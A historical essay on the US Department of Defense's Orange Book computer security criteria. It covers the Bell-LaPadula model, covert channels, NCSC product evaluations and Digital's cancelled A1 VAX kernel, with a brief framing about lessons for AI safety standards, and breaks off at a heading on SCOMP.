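# How the Orange Book Computer Security Criteria Became Obsolete, and What This Suggests for AI Safety Standards

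## What the Orange Book was and which computers it was written for

The Orange Book, named for the colour of its cover, is the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (TCSEC, 1985). The department first published it in August 1983 and reissued it in December 1985 as a standard binding on all its components. It defines seven classes of computer system, from D (lowest) to A1 (highest), and sets the requirements for each. The National Computer Security Center (NCSC), part of the National Security Agency (NSA), examined commercial products against those requirements and published the ratings. Government buyers could then name a class in their purchase specifications.

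Steven Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) traces the evaluations from 1984 to 1998 and concludes that the criteria and their underlying model of security largely fell out of use. Lipner reviewed the Orange Book before it was published, so his is a participant's account. He calls the history a cautionary tale for people who want to mandate better security. Safety rules and certification schemes for artificial intelligence (AI) carry a similar risk, because a standard fitted closely to one generation of systems may fit the next one badly. How far the comparison holds depends on what the Orange Book was fitted to.

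### Many users on one mainframe

Through most of the 1960s, military computers ran jobs in batches, one queue at a time. An agency with classified work could protect it mainly by locking the computer in a vault and admitting only people with the right clearance. A clearance is the government's formal finding that a person may see information up to a given level: Confidential, Secret or Top Secret.

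Time-sharing removed that protection. A time-sharing system serves many people, each at a terminal that may be miles from the machine, and switches between their programs so quickly that each person seems to have the computer to themselves. Their programs and files share the same memory and disks. If one user holds a Top Secret clearance and another holds none, only the operating system prevents the second from reading the first's data.

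There was demand for such mixed use. A defence contractor in St. Louis wanted to sell local businesses spare time, over remote terminals, on the mainframe it used for classified fighter-aircraft work, and the Department of Defense had no policy that covered the request. Lipner describes two Air Force cases. The Military Airlift Command ran a largely unclassified cargo and passenger service, but on rare occasions it had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. By 1970 it wanted to process those missions on a mainframe that uncleared people also used. The Air Force Data Service Center in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearances to write models that analysts would then run on Top Secret data. Both needed multilevel security, in which one system holds information at several classification levels, serves users with different clearances, and leaks nothing between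 levels.

In October 1967 the Defense Science Board, which advises the department on technology, set up a task force on the problem under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. The task force reported in 1970. According to Lipner's summary, the Ware Report found that the technology of the day could not protect classified information on a system that uncleared people also used, and that the designers of ordinary commercial software had never included the necessary controls, so the Airlift Command could not have what it had asked for. The department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) had funded a prototype called ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system with features to protect labelled classified files. But an Air Force review in 1969 judged its risks and limitations too great, and the project wound down.

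The Air Force users kept their requirements. Roger Schell, an Air Force major with a new doctorate in computer science, took up the problem in 1971, and his commanding officer pressed him to get expert backing. This led to a panel headed by James Anderson and Ted Glaser, which met six times in 1972. The Anderson Report estimated that the lack of secure multilevel systems cost 100 million dollars a year, and it laid out a research programme to develop them. Its central idea was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access to information and is simple enough for people to analyse completely.

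### From building secure systems to rating commercial ones

Lipner, reading the Anderson Report forty years later, is surprised that it does not discuss a computer industry with customers other than the government. The panel assumed that secure computers would be developed the way military technology usually is, with the government paying for the research, writing a specification and inviting suppliers to build to it. The Air Force and ARPA acted on that assumption for several years. Their most ambitious effort, Project Guardian, aimed to rebuild Multics around a small core that would enforce the security rules. Multics was a time-sharing system sold by Honeywell, and security had been one of its original design goals. Some senior Air Force executives thought that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and the project never received full funding and was over by 1976. By the late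 1970s ARPA was paying for at least four successors, including secure versions of Unix and of an IBM system. But government contractors were doing the work, and nobody had yet worked out how to get the results into products that computer makers sold.

The government then changed its strategy. It would publish criteria, vendors would build their own products to meet them, and government evaluators would rate the results. Stephen Walker, who had run ARPA's security research and moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978, became the main force behind this plan. Lipner does not find the origin of the change completely clear. One account credits a 1977 workshop on computer auditing, but the workshop's report did not explicitly call for evaluating commercial products. Vendors disliked the new plan less than the old one, because a rating constrained their products less than a government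 specification would have. The plan also left vendors to decide what to build and when to replace it, so the criteria would have to follow their products, a drawback that mattered later.

In 1979 Grace Nibaldi of MITRE, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, wrote the first full plan for such evaluations. It had seven levels. Level 0 was for unevaluated products, and every level above 1 required extensive controls based on classification labels. In January 1981 the Department of Defense set up a Computer Security Center to develop and run the scheme. Walker had considered placing the centre in the civilian standards agency, but the department chose the NSA, and Schell became deputy director. A public draft followed in May 1982, and the final text came out on 15 August 1983. By the time the text was reissued in 1985 as *DoD Standard 5200.28*, the centre had been renamed the National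 Computer Security Center. It described its principal goal as encouraging the widespread availability of trusted computer systems.

That goal depended on a market. The NCSC knew that most commercial products had no label-based controls, and according to Lipner it added the two C classes for that reason. It expected vendors to start in those classes and then move up to higher ones. The Department of Defense conceded in the standard that many people saw trusted systems as serving only national security, and that until this changed, there would not be the consensus needed to get such systems built.

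### Two kinds of requirement, seven classes

The criteria set requirements for both functionality and assurance. Functionality means a product's security features, such as passwords, access lists, labels and audit logs. Assurance means the grounds for believing that those features work and that nobody can bypass them, such as tests, design documents, source code analysis and, at the highest level, mathematical proof. Two products with identical features can deserve very different degrees of trust, but the Orange Book rates functionality and assurance together on a single scale, a choice already disputed in 1982.

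The table shows what each class adds to the one below it. The last column lists systems that the 1982 draft, or Schell in a speech that May, named as likely candidates. Lipner reports that the NCSC removed such examples before publication. The examples were expectations, not ratings, but they show which machines the drafters had in mind.

| Class | Functionality added | Assurance added | Candidate in 1982 |
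|---|---|---|---|
| D, minimal protection | None | None; the class is for products that fail evaluation for a higher one | – |
| C1, discretionary security protection | Passwords; users decide which people or groups may use their files | Tests of the features against the manuals; a search for obvious ways round them | Most mature commercial operating systems, such as Unix |
| C2, controlled access protection | Access control down to the single user; an audit trail for each person; no leftover data in reused storage | A search for obvious flaws in the isolation of resources and the protection of audit data | Add-on security packages for IBM's MVS |
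| B1, labeled security protection | Classification labels on users' programs and on files; access rules based on them; labels on printed output | A model of the security policy; expert analysis of design, source code and object code; removal of the flaws found | Honeywell's GCOS 3, as modified for military command centres |
| B2, structured protection | Label rules for all resources, devices included; a trusted path for login | A formal policy model with proof of its consistency; a modular design; a search for covert storage channels; control of changes to the software | Multics, as modified for the Pentagon |
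| B3, security domains | Lists that exclude named people; automatic warnings to a security administrator | A protection mechanism small enough to analyse; a search for all covert channels; secure recovery after a crash; no design flaws found in testing | Multics, had Project Guardian finished it |
| A1, verified design | None | A formal specification of the design, checked against the policy model and mapped to the source code; secure delivery to customers | Honeywell's SCOMP; secure versions of Unix and of IBM's VM/370 |

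The lower classes in the table mainly require security features, while the upper classes mainly add requirements for assurance. A1 requires the same features as B3 but stronger evidence that they work. The drafts had an eighth class, A2, for systems with formally verified source code, but the final text discussed this only as a future possibility. The Department of Defense explained why a vendor could not reach the higher classes just by adding features. When security is added to an existing system, the parts that matter for protection are spread through most of the code, so nobody can analyse it all and confidence has to rest on tests. No test of something as complex as a computer system is exhaustive, so a later attack may still succeed, and such systems belong in the lower classes.

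Under the guidelines for evaluators, a team testing a system for a C rating had to have at least two people, devise at least five attacks of their own, and spend one to three months on testing. A B rating required at least fifteen attacks over two to four months, and an A rating required at least twenty-five attacks over three to six months.

### The reference monitor and the two rules

Behind the upper classes stands the Anderson panel's reference monitor. In this scheme the active parties are "subjects", in practice mostly running programs that act for a user, and the things they use are "objects", such as files, directories and devices. The reference monitor sits between them. Any mechanism that implements it must meet three requirements:

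1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system invokes it on every access, without exception.
3. It is small enough for analysis and testing whose completeness people can assure.

Schell called the hardware and software that implement a reference monitor the security kernel. Few commercial systems had one, and the Department of Defense wanted to rate systems without one too, so the criteria use a broader term, the trusted computing base, for all the parts of a system that the enforcement of its security policy depends on. In a well-designed B3 system this is a small kernel, and everything outside it can be faulty or even hostile without endangering the policy, while in a C1 system it may be the entire operating system. The department warned that confidence gets harder to justify as the amount of code in the trusted computing base grows.

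A reference monitor needs a policy to enforce. Here the criteria draw on the work of David Bell and Leonard LaPadula at MITRE, who in the 1970s turned the military rules for handling secrets into mathematics. In their model a security level has two parts, a rank $h$ (Unclassified, Confidential, Secret, Top Secret) and a set $C$ of categories, which mark special subjects that need separate authorisation. One level dominates another when its rank is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's:

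$(h_1, C_1)$ dominates $(h_2, C_2)$ if and only if $h_1 \ge h_2$ and $C_1 \supseteq C_2$.

Some pairs of levels are not comparable at all. A Top Secret clearance without the nuclear category does not dominate a Confidential file that carries it. With this relation in hand, the model needs two rules:

- **Simple security condition:** a subject may read an object only if the subject's level dominates the object's. This is the rule against reading up.
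- **\*-property ("star property"):** a subject may write to an object only if the object's level dominates the subject's. This is the rule against writing down.

It follows that a program can both read and write an object only when the two have the same level. Bell and LaPadula also proved by induction that if a system starts in a secure state and every permitted operation leads from one secure state to another, no sequence of permitted operations produces an insecure state. The proof does not show that a given piece of software matches the model, which is why the upper classes require so much evidence on that point. The model also exempts certain "trusted subjects" from the rule against writing down, which critics later cited in arguments against the model.

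### A Trojan horse under both kinds of control

The reason for the rule against reading up is obvious. The rule against writing down is less intuitive, but it is needed because a Top Secret clearance means the government trusts a person not to give secrets away, and that clearance doesn't cover the programs the person runs.

In the Pentagon case, suppose a programmer with a Secret clearance writes a modelling program, and an analyst with a Top Secret clearance runs it. The programmer has hidden a few extra lines in the program, making it a Trojan horse, which is a useful program with a concealed function that abuses the authority of whoever runs it. The analyst keeps a Top Secret file, *targets*, and the programmer owns a Secret file, *scratch*.

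Under discretionary access control, the kind found in C1 and C2 systems, a file's owner decides who may use it. The analyst has set the access list for *targets* so that only she can read it. The programmer has set the access list for *scratch* so that the analyst can write to it.

1. The analyst starts the program. It runs under her identity and with all her permissions.
2. The hidden code opens *targets* for reading. Her name is on the list, and the system allows it.
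3. The hidden code opens *scratch* for writing. Her name is on that list too, and the system allows it.
4. The code copies one file into the other. The next day the programmer opens his own file and reads the contents of *targets*.

Every check worked as designed. The access lists record what the analyst may do, but the operating system cannot distinguish an action she intended from one taken by a stranger's code running under her account. Stricter settings would not have prevented the theft, because the hidden code could change the settings on her own files as easily as she could.

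Under mandatory access control, the system compares labels, and users cannot override the result. The analyst's session and every program she starts run at Top Secret. Step 2 still succeeds, because Top Secret dominates Top Secret. Step 3 fails because *Scratch* is a Secret file and Secret does not dominate Top Secret. The system refuses the write regardless of what the access list permits.

The hidden code's other options also fail. It can create a new file, but it can only write to files labelled Top Secret or higher, which the programmer cannot read. It cannot relabel *targets* as Secret, because lowering a label requires special authorisation. If the analyst logs in at the Secret level instead, the program can write to *scratch* but can no longer read *targets*. The strongest argument for this approach is that it protects the data even when nobody knows the hidden code exists.

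It also has clear limits, because the two rules only keep secrets from moving to a lower level. If the programmer held a Top Secret clearance, his Trojan horse could copy *targets* into a Top Secret file of his own. The label rules permit copying within a level, so only the leaky discretionary controls could prevent this. The rules also don't stop the hidden code from corrupting *targets* or filling it with false figures, and they even allow a Secret program to write into a Top Secret file.

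The drafters disagreed about the lowest class at which the rule against writing down should apply. According to Lipner, the 1982 draft required labels at B1 but expressly did not require systems to stop an untrusted program from writing classified data where a less cleared user could read it. Such a system would have labelled both files correctly and still let the Trojan horse leak the data. The final text restored the rule, mainly so that software written for a B1 system would run unchanged on a B2 one. NCSC staff called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels" because they assumed vendors would soon move past it.

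### Covert channels

A hostile program that cannot write to a Secret file may still be able to signal to a cooperating program. The Department of Defense defined a covert channel as a communication channel that a process can exploit to transfer information in violation of the security policy, and it distinguished two types. In a storage channel, one process changes something that another can observe, such as the amount of free disk space. In a timing channel, one process varies its use of the machine so that another can detect a change in response time.

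A file lock can serve as a simple storage channel. Many systems lock a file while a program is reading it, so that no other program can change it partway through. Suppose a Trojan horse runs at Top Secret, an accomplice program runs at Secret, and both can open a harmless Secret file, such as a table of airport codes. Both programs are written to use the same timing, a hundred ticks a second. To send a 1, the Trojan horse holds the table open for reading for one tick, and to send a 0, it leaves the table alone. At each tick the accomplice tries to open the table for writing, and records a 1 if the table is locked and a 0 if the attempt succeeds.

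Neither program breaks a rule, because the Trojan horse reads a file below its own level and the accomplice writes to a file at its own level. The reference monitor therefore approves every access, even though the contents of *targets* pass from Top Secret to Secret one bit at a time.

At 100 bits a second, the channel carries 360,000 bits an hour, or 45,000 eight-bit characters. If a typed page has 2,000 characters, that is about 22 pages an hour, or 540 a day. The table applies the same arithmetic to the three rates in the Orange Book's guideline on covert channels. Its last column uses a 56-bit key because that was the key length of the Data Encryption Standard, the federal cipher of the period.

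| Rate | Guidance in the Orange Book | Time to leak a typed page | Time to leak a 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | Anything faster counts as "high", and a multilevel system should not contain it | 2 minutes 40 seconds | About half a second |
| 1 bit per second | Anything slower is acceptable in most settings | About 4½ hours | 56 seconds |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to audit anything faster, wherever possible | About 44 hours | 9 minutes 20 seconds |

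The department tolerated slow channels because the usual ways of closing them, such as adding delays or giving each security level its own share of a resource, also slow the machine down for honest users. It set the top figure at 100 bits per second because many computer terminals ran at roughly that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a commonly used device could print. The threshold was therefore based on the office equipment of the early 1980s. The harm from a leak depends on what leaks, and a system well inside the "acceptable" range could still give away an encryption key in a minute or two.

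### What the criteria took for granted

The Department of Defense meant the criteria to be independent of any application. It said that the assurance requirements would apply to every kind of computer without special interpretation, but that the feature requirements might need interpretation for communications processors or embedded systems. Still, the criteria are written for a general-purpose operating system on a shared computer in a military or government computer room.

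The Orange Book assumes a single machine, in which one trusted computing base identifies every user and file and controls every access. It treats connections to the outside as communication channels and devices, which the system must designate as carrying information at either one security level or several. Its classes don't specify what happens when two computers that have different ratings, or that identify users differently, exchange data as equals.

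The Orange Book assumes that a computer has a staff. Its requirements refer throughout to a system administrator, to operators and, in the upper classes, to a security administrator who receives warnings. Each product must come with a manual for running a secure facility. By the department's definition, even a perfect trusted computing base depends on these people entering each user's clearance correctly. The requirements make no provision for a personal computer whose owner is its only user and administrator.

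In the Orange Book, security mainly means secrecy. The department wanted the features to satisfy trust requirements "with particular emphasis on preventing the disclosure of data". The criteria also require the security mechanism to be protected against tampering, and from B1 upward testers had to check that no user could make the system stop responding to others. But the classes are ranked by the strength of the barriers between classification levels, so a bank that worries more about who alters an account than who reads it gains little by moving from C2 to B1.

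From class B1 upward, the Orange Book requires all data to have an accurate label. When unlabelled data arrives, an authorised person must tell the system its level. Printed pages must show their classification at the top and bottom. The guidelines recommend that systems support at least 16 levels and 64 categories. This scheme suits the few organisations that already stamp classifications on their paper documents and have written rules about who may do so.

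Finally, the evaluation process required a product that changed little. A formal evaluation began only when the product and its documentation were complete, and the vendor had to supply design documents, source code and a working copy. Testing alone took one to six months. The rating then applied to the version the team had examined, and the department wanted a new evaluation whenever a change might affect the protection mechanisms. This was reasonable for a mainframe operating system with a long service life, but it became a heavier burden for every vendor that shipped new versions faster than evaluators could examine the old ones.

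## Rating ordinary commercial operating systems

In 1982 the Orange Book's drafters listed IBM's Resource Access Control Facility (RACF) and a competing product, ACF2, as likely C2 products. Both were add-ons for MVS, the operating system of IBM's large mainframes. RACF kept lists of who could use which files and recorded what they did with them. The NCSC finished evaluating RACF in 1984 and ACF2 at about the same time. ACF2 received C2, but RACF received the lower C1 rating.

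Lipner found no document that explains the result, but discussions at the time centred on "object reuse", the C2 requirement that storage hold no leftover data when it passes to a new file. On many systems, deleting a file only removes its entry from an index and marks its disk space as free, so the data stay on the disk until something overwrites them. If the system gives that space to another user's new file, that user's program can read the old contents before writing over them. Access lists don't help, because the second user owns the new file. The simplest fix is to overwrite the space with zeros, but on a disk that writes one megabyte a second, deleting a 20-megabyte file would then take 20 seconds instead of a moment. IBM's engineers thought the loss of speed was excessive, but ACF2 had the control and customers still bought it.

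Schaefer, who was the NCSC's chief scientist and handed IBM the certificate, remembers it differently in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* He says the problem was the audit trail, which IBM's customers wanted to be able to switch off to make their machines faster. C2 requires both an audit trail and the clearing of reused storage, so either gap could have kept RACF, the only product ever rated C1, from getting a C2. In both accounts, IBM put speed ahead of a requirement. Schaefer adds that he and the NCSC's director were more embarrassed than IBM was, because the drafters had used RACF as their model of C2 auditing.

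### From proposal to rating

RACF came back to the NCSC a few years later as one component of MVS/ESA, which IBM submitted for class B1. Hammer (1989), in *Rating Maintenance Phase Program*, an NCSC guide for vendors, and the National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report IBM MVS/ESA* (1990) together describe the route such a product took:

1. **Proposal.** The vendor sent in a proposal. The NCSC assessed the company, the market for the product and whether it could evaluate the product at all.
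2. **Preliminary review.** A small expert team looked quickly at the system and wrote a short report on its condition, its development schedule and the class it might reach.
3. **Vendor assistance.** While the vendor developed the product, an evaluation team read the design specifications and answered questions about whether the design would meet the class.
4. **Design analysis.** The team studied the design in depth, mainly from documents and with little use of the system itself. The vendor declared a "code freeze", after which it could test and fix the product but not otherwise change it.
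5. **First board review.** The team wrote an assessment of the design, and a Technical Review Board considered whether the product could sustain an evaluation at the class the vendor wanted.
6. **Formal evaluation.** The team tested the finished product and compared it with every requirement of the class. The vendor could not develop that release any further.
7. **Rating.** The board recommended a class and the head of the product evaluation division ratified it. The NCSC then added the product to its Evaluated Products List and published a final report.

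The NCSC charged vendors nothing for this, but vendors paid for their own staff and paperwork. For MVS/ESA, a team of seven from the NCSC and the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research centre, began design analysis in April 1989. The system received its B1 rating 17 months later, on 17 September 1990. Those 17 months do not include the first three steps.

The rating covered specific releases of seven programs, including RACF version 1.9, running together on two families of IBM mainframe. An appendix listed the permitted disk drives, tape drives, printers and terminals. Customers also had to use the most secure configuration described in the system's manual. RACF now had an ERASE option to deal with object reuse.

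### "Named objects" and the missing examples

In Lipner's view, anyone who read the Orange Book should have foreseen RACF's problem with object reuse. Other requirements were harder to interpret. At C2 a system must control access to "named objects (e.g. files and programs)", and at B1 its label rules must cover all the "storage objects" under its control. The people who wrote those phrases had worked on the same military projects for years and shared a vocabulary, but the evaluators who applied them came from the government and its research centres, and the NCSC hired many of its evaluators straight from university.

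Evaluators and vendors argued over whether a message channel counted as an object. An operating system keeps such a channel in memory so that one running program can pass data to another. Users never see it, and it may vanish when the programs finish. If it doesn't count as an object, a C2 system needs no access list for it and no audit record of its use. At B1, excluding it could defeat the label rules altogether, because a Trojan horse running at Top Secret could send a file through the channel to a program running at Secret. If the channel does count, the vendor has to add checks, audit records and tests for it and for every similar mechanism in a system that may have grown for twenty years. Evaluators and vendors also argued over whether computer operators, who had physical access to the machine and its disks, had to log in and leave an audit trail like everyone else.

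The examples in the 1982 draft might have settled some of these arguments. Schell had proposed them so that each class would be based on real engineering. A vendor could have pointed to one and asked for the same treatment. Lipner writes that removing the examples forced, or enabled, the evaluation teams to interpret the text without reference to any real system.

But the examples were poor guides, and RACF was not the only one to fall short of its class. The usual Unix permissions distinguish only a file's owner, one group and everybody else. Schaefer notes that they would have failed C2's requirement to control access for named individuals, unless the system had very few users. KVM/370, a secure version of an IBM system that gives each user a simulated computer, had been a candidate for A1 but would have received a D, because its kernel had no information about how several people sharing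 one simulated computer controlled access to each other's files. If the NCSC had kept the examples, it would have had to weaken the classes or publish criteria that some of its own examples did not meet.

After August 1983, the NCSC's management refused to accept its own evaluators' experience as sufficient reason to change the wording of the criteria. It wanted the military services and agencies to adopt the criteria as a department-wide standard, and it feared that reopening the wording would delay adoption. Schaefer calls defending criteria he knew to be flawed "a painful and bitter pill".

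### Interpretations as case law

That left interpretation as the main way to adapt the criteria. At first, evaluators asked the criteria's authors what a phrase meant, but the authors often disagreed. Two NCSC managers, Dan Edwards and Mario Tinto, then decided that teams should record their decisions in detail so that the decisions could serve as precedents, like case law.

Each interpretation went through a proposal, comments, revisions and repeated review before publication. Schaefer says that this took weeks, months or years. For example, one sentence in the C2 requirements allowed the trusted computing base to control only "a defined subset" of the system's subjects and objects. It was unclear which rules applied when a program outside the subset opened a file inside it, or whether the system had to audit programs that it did not control. Such questions held up evaluations for months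 at a time, until nearly everyone agreed on an answer. Meanwhile the vendor had to choose a design, and a later ruling might overturn any advice the evaluators gave. Sometimes the vendor's hardware became obsolete before they agreed, and the vendor cancelled the project.

Schaefer also observed that interpretations always seemed to add requirements, never simply to clarify them. People at the NCSC called this "criteria creep". It affected even evaluations already in progress, so a vendor could start work towards one version of C2 and then have to meet a stricter one.

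Much of the debate survives in an online forum that the NCSC's evaluation staff opened in 1985 on its own Multics system, where evaluators and vendors could discuss the meaning of the criteria. By 2000 it held more than 2,500 entries. In one from March 1988, "security relevant" is defined as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Lipner quotes this to illustrate the evaluators' outlook, though he cautions that most entries are technical and that evaluators and vendors were not simply adversaries. He does find an adversarial tone in some exchanges from the mid and late 1980s, when vendors were realising that a rating would be harder to get than they had believed.

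A former vendor employee told Lipner about a distributed system whose trusted computing base was a dedicated microcomputer that ran only evaluated software. The evaluators ruled that a computer used only for administration must still isolate its trusted part from other programs. That isolation is essential on a mainframe, where the operating system shares the machine with programs that anyone may have written, but it served no purpose on the administrative computer, which had no untrusted users and ran no untrusted programs.

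The same evaluators made the vendor build a tool to report who had access to what, because they were unfamiliar with how the product controlled access. In the employee's view, the evaluators "made up" an interpretation whenever a product did not match their idea of how a system should work. This is one vendor's account, and an evaluator might have replied that a customer could someday load other software onto that computer. Still, nobody shared the computer, and the isolation requirement that the evaluators enforced on it came from shared mainframes.

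### Design documents and the case for strictness

The demand for documents grew in a similar way. For C2 and B1, the Orange Book requires a user's guide to the security features, a manual for administrators, test records and a modest amount of design documentation: a "philosophy of protection", a description of the interfaces between the product's modules and, at B1, an informal model of the security policy. By the mid-1980s, evaluators were insisting on much fuller design documents for both classes.

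Few vendors had the design documents that evaluators required. Developers often left components undescribed or did not update a document when the product changed. Vendors argued that a product of moderate security should not need extensive paperwork, but the evaluators had the final say. Vendors therefore added staff or hired contractors to write the documents for the evaluators, and their own programmers did not use them. Faigin (2013), in *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a retrospective for the Orange Book's thirtieth anniversary, objects that documents written after the fact do not improve assurance.

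The evaluators answered that they could not judge a system they did not understand. They had other good reasons to be strict. A procurement officer who saw "C2" on the Evaluated Products List could not check it, and Schell had argued for a few simple classes because such officers are not experts in comparing designs. Vendors also competed for the same contracts. If the NCSC had waived object reuse for RACF, it would have penalised the maker of ACF2 for doing the work. Even Schaefer, who is scathing about the delays, grants that the evaluations of Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP found technical problems, which the vendors then corrected. Faigin credits the ratings with large savings, because government sites did not each have to examine an operating system in depth before approving it for use.

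The evaluators lacked guidance on when they had checked enough. Schaefer twice pressed the NCSC's senior management to break a stalemate, once over an A1 product and once over a B2 product. He thought the "lengthy and overly cautious" process and its unpredictable cost eventually drove vendors away. Even a sound requirement could do harm if meeting it took so long that the customer bought an unrated product.

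### The expected climb and "C2 by '92"

According to Schaefer, the NCSC meant the first class in each division to be within reach of a good product from the division below. While vendors adapted their C2 products for B1, the NCSC intended them to start building new systems for B2 and above, which it regarded as the real work. Conference papers from the 1980s contain hints that several vendors started such systems.

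Lipner counted the completed evaluations in each year from 1984 to 1998. The table adds up his figures for two periods.

| Class | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| B2, B3 and A1 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| All classes | 20 | 56 | 76 |

In the first seven years, the NCSC completed about three evaluations a year, and the upper classes were nearly empty. Few customers wanted label-based controls, and vendors cancelled some of the systems they had begun for the upper classes. Purchasing rules could also keep the first vendor to reach a class from winning much business until a rival caught up. Schaefer recalls a procurement officer who refused to let the Air Force require "a B2 or equivalent" operating system. The officer ruled the requirement anticompetitive because Multics was the only B2 product on the list.

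In the late 1980s the NCSC turned its attention to the lower ratings, with the slogan "C2 by '92". The formal policy behind the slogan dates from 1987, when a government committee on telecommunications and information security required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems. The aim was to attract vendors by creating demand. Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems, so government customers soon found it hard to buy a commercial operating system that had not been through a C2 evaluation.

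Lipner takes the later figures as a sign that the initiative worked. The timing fits loosely, since the NCSC completed 30 evaluations by the end of 1992 and 46 more in the next six years, with a peak of 17 in 1994. But C2 evaluations rose only from 12 to 20 between the two periods, while B1 evaluations rose from 4 to 24, so C2 accounts for a small part of the growth. The totals also include networks, databases and several versions of the same product, so the list had well under 76 different operating systems. Lipner warns that repeat evaluations exaggerate the rise at B1.

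Schaefer could not persuade the NCSC's own director or most of its office chiefs to use any commercial product on the list, even during the "C2 by '92" drive.

### What happened to a rating when the product changed

A rating covered only the version the team had examined, so even a small revision left the next release unrated. Hammer notes that vendors often brought out new releases every few months and kept several versions in development at once. A vendor with a release every six months would have shipped two or three during an evaluation as long as that of MVS/ESA. IBM largely avoided the problem by submitting a release that was still in development. The rated version was the one on sale in August 1990, a month before the rating, so the rating was current when it was issued, but it did not cover the next release.

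The NCSC's remedy was the Rating Maintenance Phase, known as RAMP, which it set out in full in June 1989. The vendor chose one or more employees, whom the NCSC trained as "vendor security analysts", and wrote a plan for controlling every change to the product. For each new release the analysts had to:

- decide which changes affected security, directly or indirectly;
- oversee the programming and the testing, and revise the tests where necessary;
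- bring all the documents up to date;
- write a report on the release and defend it before the Technical Review Board.

If the board was satisfied, the NCSC extended the old rating to the new release, ideally soon after it went on sale. The NCSC audited the vendor's procedures from time to time. RAMP was compulsory for products that entered evaluation at C1, C2 or B1. Until the NCSC extended the programme to higher classes in 1992, each new version of a B2, B3 or A1 system needed a complete evaluation.

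*Rating Maintenance Phase Program Document Version 2* (Bergendahl, Bottomly and colleagues, 1995) calls continual re-evaluation "both impractical and impossible", because new releases were frequent and evaluators were scarce. The programme therefore moved the burden of proof to the vendor. An analyst employed by the vendor did the same work as an evaluation team and acted in effect as the NSA's representative inside the company, with the power to approve or reject changes. The analyst's employer wanted to ship the product, and the audits were the main protection against this conflict of interest.

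Bergendahl and colleagues concede that nobody had established an objective measure of how much change was "too much" for a product to keep its rating under RAMP, so the NSA reserved the right to stop the process and demand a new evaluation. A company that bought a rated product from another vendor had to start over. New interpretations of the criteria also applied to old products, so an unchanged feature that had passed the original evaluation could fail in the next release. A product was therefore subject to criteria creep for as long as it held a rating.

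### Whether the ratings changed the products

One veteran of the programme, commenting on Faigin's retrospective, says that evaluated products were typically years behind the market, that many were rated only in configurations too limited for real use, and that "C2 by '92" did nothing to deliver assurance. But he calls the Orange Book a tremendous success at spreading knowledge of computer security from a small government circle to the companies that wrote most of the world's software. The knowledge spread first through the evaluation teams and then through engineers who changed jobs.

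Most major vendors sought a C2 rating for their operating systems, and C2 features such as individual logins, access lists and audit logs are now standard. Faigin gives "C2 by '92" part of the credit and names Windows NT as one system it influenced. He also doubts that most people have ever used the access controls on their own computers or looked at the event log. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added these features without the NCSC, and whether the NCSC's particular interpretations were worth what they cost.

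RACF and ACF2, the two IBM add-ons, were already on sale in 1982, before the Orange Book existed, so some customers were willing to pay for access control without a government rating. But according to Lipner, IBM rejected clearing reused storage in 1984 as too slow, and by 1990 RACF offered it as part of a B1 system. The criteria are the most likely reason for the change, although IBM may also have been responding to ACF2, which had the feature first.

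## The VAX security kernel and other top-rated systems

The C2 and B1 products were mostly existing operating systems with security features added, but an A1 system needed a new security kernel with a formally verified design. Digital Equipment Corporation, whose VAX machines were among the most popular minicomputers of the 1980s, worked on an A1 system for about nine years and then dropped it without selling a copy. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) reconstruct the case in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, partly from interviews and correspondence with participants.

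### Digital's A1 project, 1981 to 1990

Digital conceived the project in 1981, and a feasibility study supported it the next year. A research prototype of the kernel was running by 1984. Full field testing with outside users began only in late 1989, and Digital cancelled the product in 1990.

*A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes the kernel as a virtual-machine monitor, software that makes one computer behave like several. Each virtual machine could run VMS or ULTRIX-32, Digital's standard operating systems, with their usual applications. The kernel kept the virtual machines apart and controlled what they shared, so a site could run Secret work in one and Top Secret work in another on the same VAX. VMS was far too large for anyone to analyse completely, but the kernel did not rely on it to keep the virtual machines apart. A Trojan horse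 that took over VMS in one virtual machine would still have to get past the kernel to reach the other.

The builders aimed for an A1 rating with the hardware, the software and the microcode (the processor's built-in low-level instructions). They also guarded against subversion, in which a developer plants a trap door, a hidden way around the controls. The development machine was kept in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory that only the kernel group could enter, and it was not connected to Digital's internal network. After a successful field test, they wrote that the kernel was "capable of receiving an A1 rating".

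But that was a forecast, and Digital never finished the formal specification that A1 requires, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines. Lipner, the manager responsible for the project, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the formal work and the programming were never as closely connected as he thought ideal. The kernel was also large for something that people were supposed to analyse completely. It had almost 50,000 executable statements, whereas MITRE's demonstration kernel of the 1970s had about 1,000 instructions.

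Lipner decided to cancel the kernel for commercial reasons. The VAX model it ran on was near the end of its life, and was slow and expensive compared with Digital's newest machines. To save development time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in a building, and potential users complained. Digital was also offering, in Lipner's words, "an A1 timesharing system in a world that had largely moved to work stations". A workstation is a powerful computer for one person, so an office that bought them had less need for a shared machine that kept its users' work separate. Digital had plans to address these problems, but Lipner did not believe that sales would ever repay the cost. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential users.

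Export controls further reduced the expected market. The builders called the State Department's rules for operating systems at B3 and A1 extremely onerous, and they expected trouble with sales even to close NATO allies. The government imposed the rules because it did not want foreigners examining these systems in detail and worried that adversaries with secure computers would be harder to spy on. Both reasons make sense for an intelligence agency, but they conflicted with the NCSC's goal of making trusted systems widely available. A vendor could lose foreign customers by reaching the highest classes.

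### SCOMP, the first A1 system

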